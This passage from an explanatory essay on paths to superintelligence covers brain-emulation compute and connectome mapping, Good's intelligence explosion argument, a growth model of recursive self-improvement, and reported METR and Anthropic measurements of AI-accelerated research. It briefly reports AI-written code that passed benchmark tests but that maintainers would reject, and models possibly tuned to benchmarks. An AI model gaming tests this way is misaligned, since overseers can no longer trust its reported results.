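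Estimates also differ when they assume roughly the same level of detail. For level 4, the roadmap assumes $10^{15}$ synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second, with 10 operations per update. These factors multiply to $10^{19}$ operations per second, although the roadmap prints $10^{18}$. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. With $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, there are $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ events per second. At 1 to 100 operations each, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The roadmap's printed figure is ten times the top of that range, and the correct product is a hundred times the top, mainly because the roadmap also counts updates to synapses when no spike is arriving.

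A different method scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about $10^9$ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives an estimate of $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second, and scaling those up gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$.

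Carlsmith compares his task to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The answer doesn't reveal the smallest number that would do, so a well-designed machine might need far less than $10^{15}$. He also warns that computing power is not the main obstacle. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could already perform $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second in 2020, or 400 times his central figure, and nobody had the software to make it think like a person. (His figures also feed into the biological anchors forecast of when AI will arrive.)

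Hardware matters more for emulation. The supercomputer Fugaku would fall short of even the roadmap's printed figure for level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, computers should be able to run an emulation of a human brain before mid-century.

### What researchers have mapped and run

Mapping has advanced a long way since the roadmap, but only for small brains. Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

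| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map of synapses | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in one female's brain; about 166,000 in one male's brain and nerve cord | Whole brain of the female (2024); whole brain and nerve cord of the male (2025) | Whole female brain with simplified neurons |
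| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex (2025) | Nearly 10 million neurons of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) | Tests of speed and memory at near-human scale |

The worm map took 15 years. Researchers traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images and had to combine sections from five animals. Four decades later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, moves a virtual worm in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical, but it covers fewer than half the neurons and little of the worm's other behaviour.

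The 2024 map of the female fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, led a team that turned the map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total passes a threshold and then resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, separates what the team measured from what it assumed. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Another program predicted from the images which chemical each synapse releases. The team gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

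Even so, the model reproduces part of a fly's response to sugar. When researchers switch on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads within a few steps to the neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicts which neurons along the way should trigger the same movement without sugar. The team tested such predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies, and found that some were right and others wrong.

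In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and fed. Eon called this a brain upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on the one Shiu's team had already published, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. That link matters a lot because if engineers wrote a controller that moves the legs, the brain model might only be switching it on, and viewers couldn't tell from a video.

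Eon also plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very unlikely because just mapping the mouse's brain would probably take longer. The 2025 map of a cube of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it covers only 0.2% of the brain's volume, and people have checked just a small fraction of its neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report which estimated that a complete map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human checking. The essay's own estimate is about five years and $100 million, because of better microscopy, coloured protein labels that tell neurons apart, and AI that checks the tracing.

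Researchers can simulate brain tissue they haven't fully mapped by filling in the wiring from averages. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses that ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. Its designers used databases of cell types and connections between regions, so it doesn't copy any individual mouse. The model shows that computers can run detailed simulations of this size, but not that anyone knows enough about the brain to make them accurate.

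A Stanford project aims to model humans directly. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that its scientists plan to collect brain data for five years and train a model on it, and that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. A model fitted to recordings could predict a brain's activity without reproducing what causes it, which would make the model a simulation in the roadmap's sense.

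The distance still to go is easy to calculate:

$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{139{,}255} \approx 618{,}000$$

A human brain has about 618,000 times as many neurons as the mapped fly brain. The fly has 461 times as many neurons as the worm and was mapped 38 years later. A mouse has about 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in young zebrafish, compared with $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The $100 million estimate for a mouse is about $1.40 per neuron. At that price a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion, but the price might be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

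### What a wiring diagram leaves out

More money could solve the mapping problem, but a map alone isn't enough to copy a brain. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and a laptop has ample power to simulate its 302 neurons. They still lack the information needed to turn the map into a working nervous system.

First, wiring diagrams lack the strengths of the connections. An image shows that two neurons touch and how large the contact is, but not how much a signal from one changes the other. Suppose a neuron that makes a worm turn gets one input from a food sensor and one from a danger sensor. The worm approaches if the food signal is stronger and flees if the danger signal is stronger, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

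Much of the worm's chemical signalling also bypasses the wiring. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no direct connection to the sender. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, largely because of such chemical signalling. No attempt to simulate the worm includes neuropeptides.

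The diagram also lacks learning rules. A worm can learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm, but a diagram made from a dead animal records a single moment and doesn't show which synapses the next bad experience would have changed, or by how much. Without those rules, a human emulation's synapses would stay fixed, like the frozen weights of a language model.

Individual differences make it harder to fill these gaps with data from other animals. Up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Some of this variation may be harmless, since all the worms crawl and feed. But someone who wants to copy a particular person needs to know which differences matter.

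Recordings of neural activity can supply some of the information the map lacks. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 14 to 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Experiments that stimulate neurons are more informative, and a wiring diagram can show researchers which pairs to test. Only about 0.01% of possible pairs of fly neurons are directly connected, so testing only those pairs could cut the work about ten-thousandfold. But this would miss any influence that travels outside the wiring, as some does in the worm.

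The fly model's partial success suggests that a model can reproduce some behaviour even with crude assumptions about connection strengths and chemistry. But extending a proboscis is close to a reflex, and there is little reason to expect such assumptions to be enough to reproduce a person's memories or judgment. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend solving the problem first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure wiring, activity and chemistry in the same animal. They expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so a human emulation will depend on rules learned from smaller animals.

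### How a copy could surpass its original

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary human intelligence. Its advantages would come from being software, and the simplest is speed. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under four days. Using the roadmap's figure for level 4, this would take $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 250 Fugakus. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the hardware for an emulation at normal speed can't be spread over more than about 300 km without adding delays that a real brain doesn't have. At 100 times the speed, the limit falls to 3 km. If computing power is scarce, they expect early emulations to run slower than people.

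The ability to duplicate an emulation may matter more. Training a thousand experienced chemists takes decades, but computers could run a thousand copies of one emulated chemist as soon as they loaded the file. Supporters of scaling make the same argument about running millions of human-level systems. However, copies of one chemist would share her blind spots, so they would probably be less inventive than a thousand different people.

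Editing an emulation offers the largest gains but is the least certain to work. Researchers could enlarge its working memory, remove its need for sleep, or try many small changes and keep the best, with a saved copy to return to if something went wrong. But purposeful editing requires an understanding of the brain, which emulation is attractive for avoiding. Blind trial and error might still work, though it would mean repeatedly altering what may be a conscious person.

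### Whether partial success would help ordinary AI first

Anyone who learned enough about the brain to emulate it would probably find something useful for AI along the way, a possibility Sandberg and Bostrom raised. If researchers could work out the circuits and learning rules of the cortex and run them efficiently, they might have a general learning system long before they could copy a whole person. This is essentially Byrnes's route. It requires much less than the full roadmap because AI developers wouldn't need the contents of anyone's memory, the exact state of every synapse or most of the body's chemistry.

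David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, published in 1962, inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 artificial network for recognising patterns. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) cites all three papers. These engineers needed only a general idea from the brain, which came from recordings of single cells rather than a wiring diagram.

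More recently, most of the help has gone from AI to neuroscience. Neural networks trace the fibres in brain images, predict the chemistry of synapses and do much of the checking that once took people years. Maps of worm and fly nervous systems haven't yet given AI developers anything of comparable value. That could change if someone discovers how the cortex learns from so few examples.

The argument is right about the order of events. Useful fragments should come before a complete copy, and AI that is already strong would speed up the remaining neuroscience. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that brain research will take AI beyond human level, because developers may get there before the fragments are available. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain. People might still want emulations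 for medicine, or in the hope of surviving death.

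## The view that AI will do the research that takes it beyond human level

AI that could speed up neuroscience should also be able to speed up research on AI, most of which already happens on computers. Supporters of this view don't need to know in advance which method leads beyond human level, because they expect AI systems to find it sooner than people would, whether it is a larger model, a better world model or a learning rule borrowed from the cortex. It is hard to show that each improvement would keep leading to more, and that progress wouldn't fade after the first few.

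### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published the classic version in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
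3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. (He thought it would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.)

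The first three steps are hard to dispute if such a machine is possible. The fourth needs a premise that Good left out: the improvements must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later percentage gain is half the previous one. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Good also assumed that the machine surpasses people at everything before the process begins. Current versions of the argument start earlier, with AI that does part of the research while people do the rest, so researchers can look for the effect now.

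### Four pathways and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues treat this loop as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, all of which could operate at once:

- **Scaling.** Developers give human-level AI more compute, so that it can be larger, think for longer or run in more copies.
- **Paradigm shifts.** Researchers find a new design or a new way of learning. Most past gains in the efficiency of algorithms came from many small changes, not from breakthroughs such as the transformer.
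- **Collectives of agents.** Many AI systems divide up a problem and together surpass any one of them, much as an aircraft company can build an airliner that no single engineer could design.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI researchers and cheaper ways to run them.

The falling cost of running AI would help with all of these. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A student could then afford a research project that only the richest company can afford now, and an AI system could try ten thousand variations of it.

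Recursive improvement could also make growth hyperbolic instead of exponential. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity after a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described this possibility for self-improving machines in 1985. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so Genewein and colleagues expect the curve to flatten into an S-curve at some point. They don't know when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

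Their report names many frictions that could bend the curve:

- High-quality data or money for more hardware could run short.
- Each further gain in ability could require exponentially more effective compute.
- More advanced systems could be so expensive to run that developers can afford few copies.
- Research and large simulations could use up much of the new compute, leaving less for other work.
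- Some tasks could still need people, who would then hold up the rest.
- Today's methods could reach their natural limits by about 2030.
- Machines could lack fast ways to act on the physical world, or laws could restrict them.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how strong these frictions are. Some would hurt one pathway more than another. For example, a chip shortage would directly limit a collective of a million agents but might not stop a small team of agents from finding a better learning rule.

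### How much room lies above human skill

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala uses the psychology of expertise to argue that people are not close to the best possible performance. If they were, AI self-improvement would end quickly. He attributes expert performance largely to two abilities, recognising patterns and running mental simulations.

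A chess master sees good moves almost at once because she has learned to recognize many arrangements of pieces through years of practice. A fire commander considering whether to send a crew through the roof imagines what the fire will do next. The psychologist Gary Klein found that such mental simulations rarely involve more than about three moving parts or six steps, probably because working memory can't hold more. A machine could track hundreds of parts. It could also learn patterns from more cases than anyone meets in a career, and pass what it learned to every copy of itself.

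Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. Nobody becomes an expert at predicting something that is mostly chance, and practice helps little when feedback is late or misleading. But some amateur forecasters of world politics consistently do better than others, which suggests that even in this noisy area most people are well short of the limit.

The argument is persuasive for fields such as mathematics, where machines have since surpassed most experts. But it gives no reason to think that every field has as much room for improvement beyond human level, and it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. AI research seems to be an intermediate case, because experiments give fairly clear answers but may take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

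### A simple model of the loop

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on a contest between two effects. Better software does more research, but the easiest discoveries come first. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k \cdot S \cdot S^{p} \cdot S^{-q} = k\,S^{1+p-q}$$

- $k$ sets the starting pace.
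- The first $S$ is there because improvements are usually proportional. A method that saves 10% of the computation saves more when there is more to save.
- $S^{p}$ is the research effort, and $p$ is the return to effort. With $p = 1$, software that is twice as good does twice as much research.
- $S^{-q}$ represents ideas getting harder to find. With $q = 0.7$, the same effort brings only 62% as large a percentage improvement after each doubling of $S$. With $q = 1.3$, it brings only 41%.

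Under this equation, each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{\,q-p}$ times as long as the one before. With $p = 1$, that is 0.81 times as long if $q = 0.7$ and 1.23 times as long if $q = 1.3$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of $S$ | $q = 0.7$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
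| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| All five | 41 months | 60 months | 95 months |

With $q = 0.7$, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within the first 64 months, which is the hyperbolic growth that Solomonoff described. With $q = 1.3$, software still becomes 32 times as good in about eight years, but that is too slow to count as an explosion. A modest difference in $q$ separates these outcomes, and nobody has measured $q$ well for AI research.

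The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect acceleration to last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest step, and that large increases in computing power often bring only small gains in performance. One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that sustaining the steady doubling of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

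The chip example is weaker than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. If 21 doublings made progress 18 times as hard, $q$ was only about 0.2. A workforce that improved in step with its product could easily have overcome that. But Bloom and colleagues also found that research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, which implies a $q$ well above 1. Thorstad is right that acceleration needs evidence, but we can't tell from this history which of the two cases AI research resembles.

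Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, disputes how strong the loop is. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he points out that companies are already more intelligent than any person. Intel used tens of thousands of people and vast numbers of its own processors to design better processors, and no intelligence explosion followed. One reply is that $p$ was low because Intel still had to hire and train its engineers, however good its processors became. AI research could have a much higher $p$ because the product is itself a researcher. That reply depends on AI being able to replace researchers, rather than just assist them as Intel's computers assisted its engineers.

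### Compute for experiments

The model's most serious omission is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, growing with the square root of each. If software improves while the supply of chips stays fixed, $p$ falls from 1 to 0.5. Even with the favourable $q$ of 0.7, each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

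Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which pushes $p$ back up. This helps less if the important experiments must be nearly as large as the best current model, since those need more compute as models grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 using data on four leading AI companies. Extra researchers could make up for a lack of compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the largest models, and outsiders can't easily check which version's assumption is right.

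In a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham present a newer economic model of AI research. They use it to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which is a higher bar than showing that AI speeds up research. AI contributes very little to a task until it can do it reliably, and then it contributes a lot. Progress can therefore speed up sharply as AI takes over a series of tasks, even if $p$ is lower than $q$ in the long run.

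The simple model also leaves out the weeks or months a large training run takes, the early period when people do most of the work, and any ceiling on $S$. It treats compute as fixed, although companies are buying more of it every year. That growth speeds up progress, but it comes from investment and chip production and would continue for a while without any feedback.

### What Anthropic measured

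Evidence on the loop has come mostly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company said it had not reached that point, but reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years.

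Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that producing eight times as much code would make researchers more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions. The gain is less than eightfold because coding is only part of research. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for code that AI writes. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

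Anthropic also tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the estimated acceleration depends heavily on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. If the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

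In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI without going much faster if people could have done that quarter quickly themselves. Anthropic said it had not yet shown a sustained doubling of its pace.

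### METR's assessment

Anthropic invited METR to test such claims against its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

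On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

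Unreleased models account for part of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models. Looking only at released models would therefore show less acceleration.

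The result also depends on other choices. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

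Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's researchers reached this estimate partly by eliminating other causes. They were confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out the alternative explanation Todd raised in May. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it lasted.

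The Indian Express reported that staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. The polls are still compatible with METR's estimate, because if half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half goes no faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

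Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding this evidence leaves the 80% figure resting largely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report some disagreement within METR's team.

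The doubling matters for policy because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold there. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the company must take extra precautions when it sees AI double the usual pace of progress, or expects it to. METR's central estimates are that progress is running at twice the usual pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the usual, slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than that gap.

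In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

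Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that this rested on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. The day before it told the regulators, Anthropic had said in its report on the new Mythos 5.2 model that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the research is heading. Neither is a measurement of a completed loop, in which one generation of AI speeds up the next by more than the last generation did.

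METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in its final view. A single year at double speed could be the start of the pattern in the $q = 0.7$ column, or a one-off gain from giving every researcher a good assistant. Further evidence that each new model shortens the time to the next would favour the first explanation.

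### Data and research judgement

The doubt about checkable tasks applies to this evidence too. METR's main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to verify may have sped up less. Even in software, passing a test can be a poor guide to quality. METR reports in another note that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a widely used benchmark.

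Supporters can reply that AI research is fairly easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces error for the same compute. AI could therefore improve itself quickly even if it remained mediocre at work that is hard to check. The result might be a machine that far surpasses people in mathematics and programming but falls short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Meeting that definition would require AI researchers to invent methods that learn from much less feedback. They might succeed, and that possibility is probably the strongest reason to think that narrow progress could become general. But fast progress in checkable work doesn't guarantee that such methods exist or are easy to find.

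People still choose most of the problems. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it does.

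If human decisions take up a fifth of the time in a research project, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times as fast. Supporters expect AI to learn to make these decisions too. A large developer has records of thousands of experiments, and a model could use them to practise predicting which of two proposals worked better. This would teach it to judge the kinds of ideas people have already tried, but might help it less with unusual ones.

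AI could also make up for weaker judgement by testing more ideas, but this uses more compute. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five needs five experiments, on average, for each success, while a system whose ideas work one time in fifty needs fifty. If each experiment is a large training run, the system could write its code in seconds and still spend most of its time waiting for chips.

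## The view that no known route will get there soon, or at all

A shortage of chips would slow the routes described so far without ruling any of them out. Some researchers with deeper doubts argue that machines lack something no known method can supply, that enthusiasts misjudge the significance of recent progress, or that powerful AI will change the world much more slowly than its developers expect. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave one of the longest estimates, suspecting that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

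### Dreyfus and the skills nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, made the best-known philosophical case against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people understand the world mainly by dealing with it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people usually respond to a situation directly, without consulting rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver just changes gear.
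2. To respond well, they have to see what matters in the situation. This depends on a background of customs, habits and bodily experience.
3. Nobody can turn that background into a complete set of rules, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies.
4. A computer can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts, so it can't acquire such skills.

Most adults know how close to stand to a friend, a stranger or someone with a bad cold. A programmer could start by setting a distance for each, but would then need exceptions for noisy rooms, crowded lifts and funerals, and further exceptions to those.

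This was a strong objection to the AI of 1972, and programs built from handwritten rules did run into the trouble he described. The objection doesn't apply as easily to learned systems, because the fourth premise is no longer true in the sense the argument needs. A neural network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody has to write rules for particular situations such as funerals.

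When Dreyfus reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that networks avoid the need for written rules, but he now objected to how they generalise. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may pick one that no person would consider relevant. He told the story of a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs of a forest, until its designers realised that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different light from those without. The story may be apocryphal, but researchers have since documented many real cases like it. Dreyfus thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a similar body.

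Language models count against that claim. They have no bodies, yet they give sensible answers about lifts and funerals, apparently because people's writing contains much of the background that nobody could list. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades trying to give a computer common sense, cited a human case that also counts against it, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, could not use her hands, and had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, had feelings, and lived among other people. She did, but it is unclear how much of this she needed in order to learn what she knew.

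A narrower version of Dreyfus's argument still holds for physical skills, such as nursing a patient or repairing an old roof. Robots remain poor at these. But his argument was about human-like skill, and a machine might not need that to go far beyond people in mathematics or chemistry.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist in the Netherlands, and her colleagues make a much stronger claim than Dreyfus did. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents what they say is a proof that nobody can build it in practice by learning from data.

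They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the behaviour people show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She succeeds if, with a probability that isn't negligible, she finds a program $A$ no longer than some limit $K$ for which

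$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in at most $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a question and 10 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may be tiny and may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Van Rooij and her co-authors set this very low bar on purpose, because if even this is infeasible, real human-like AI must be too.

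A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^3$. It is intractable if every method eventually needs far more steps, such as $2^n$. At a billion steps per second, a method that takes $n^3$ steps handles $n = 100$ in a thousandth of a second. One that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 13 days for $n = 50$ and 40 trillion years for $n = 100$. Strictly speaking, the theorem shows that the learning problem is "NP-hard", which makes it intractable only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

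The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1, along with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable in the sense just described. The rest is a proof by contradiction:

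1. Suppose a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to that method, with the strings as "situations" and the 0s and 1s as "behaviour".
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly and with high probability. Hirahara showed that nobody can, so the fast method doesn't exist.

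Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy" that is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They add that building it piece by piece cannot avoid this result, because anyone who could build the parts and join them quickly would have solved the whole problem.

The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning between the informal account and the proof. Dr. Ingenia starts with data on human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on the examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and therefore on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and useless on those puzzles, in which case the proof would reach no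 contradiction.

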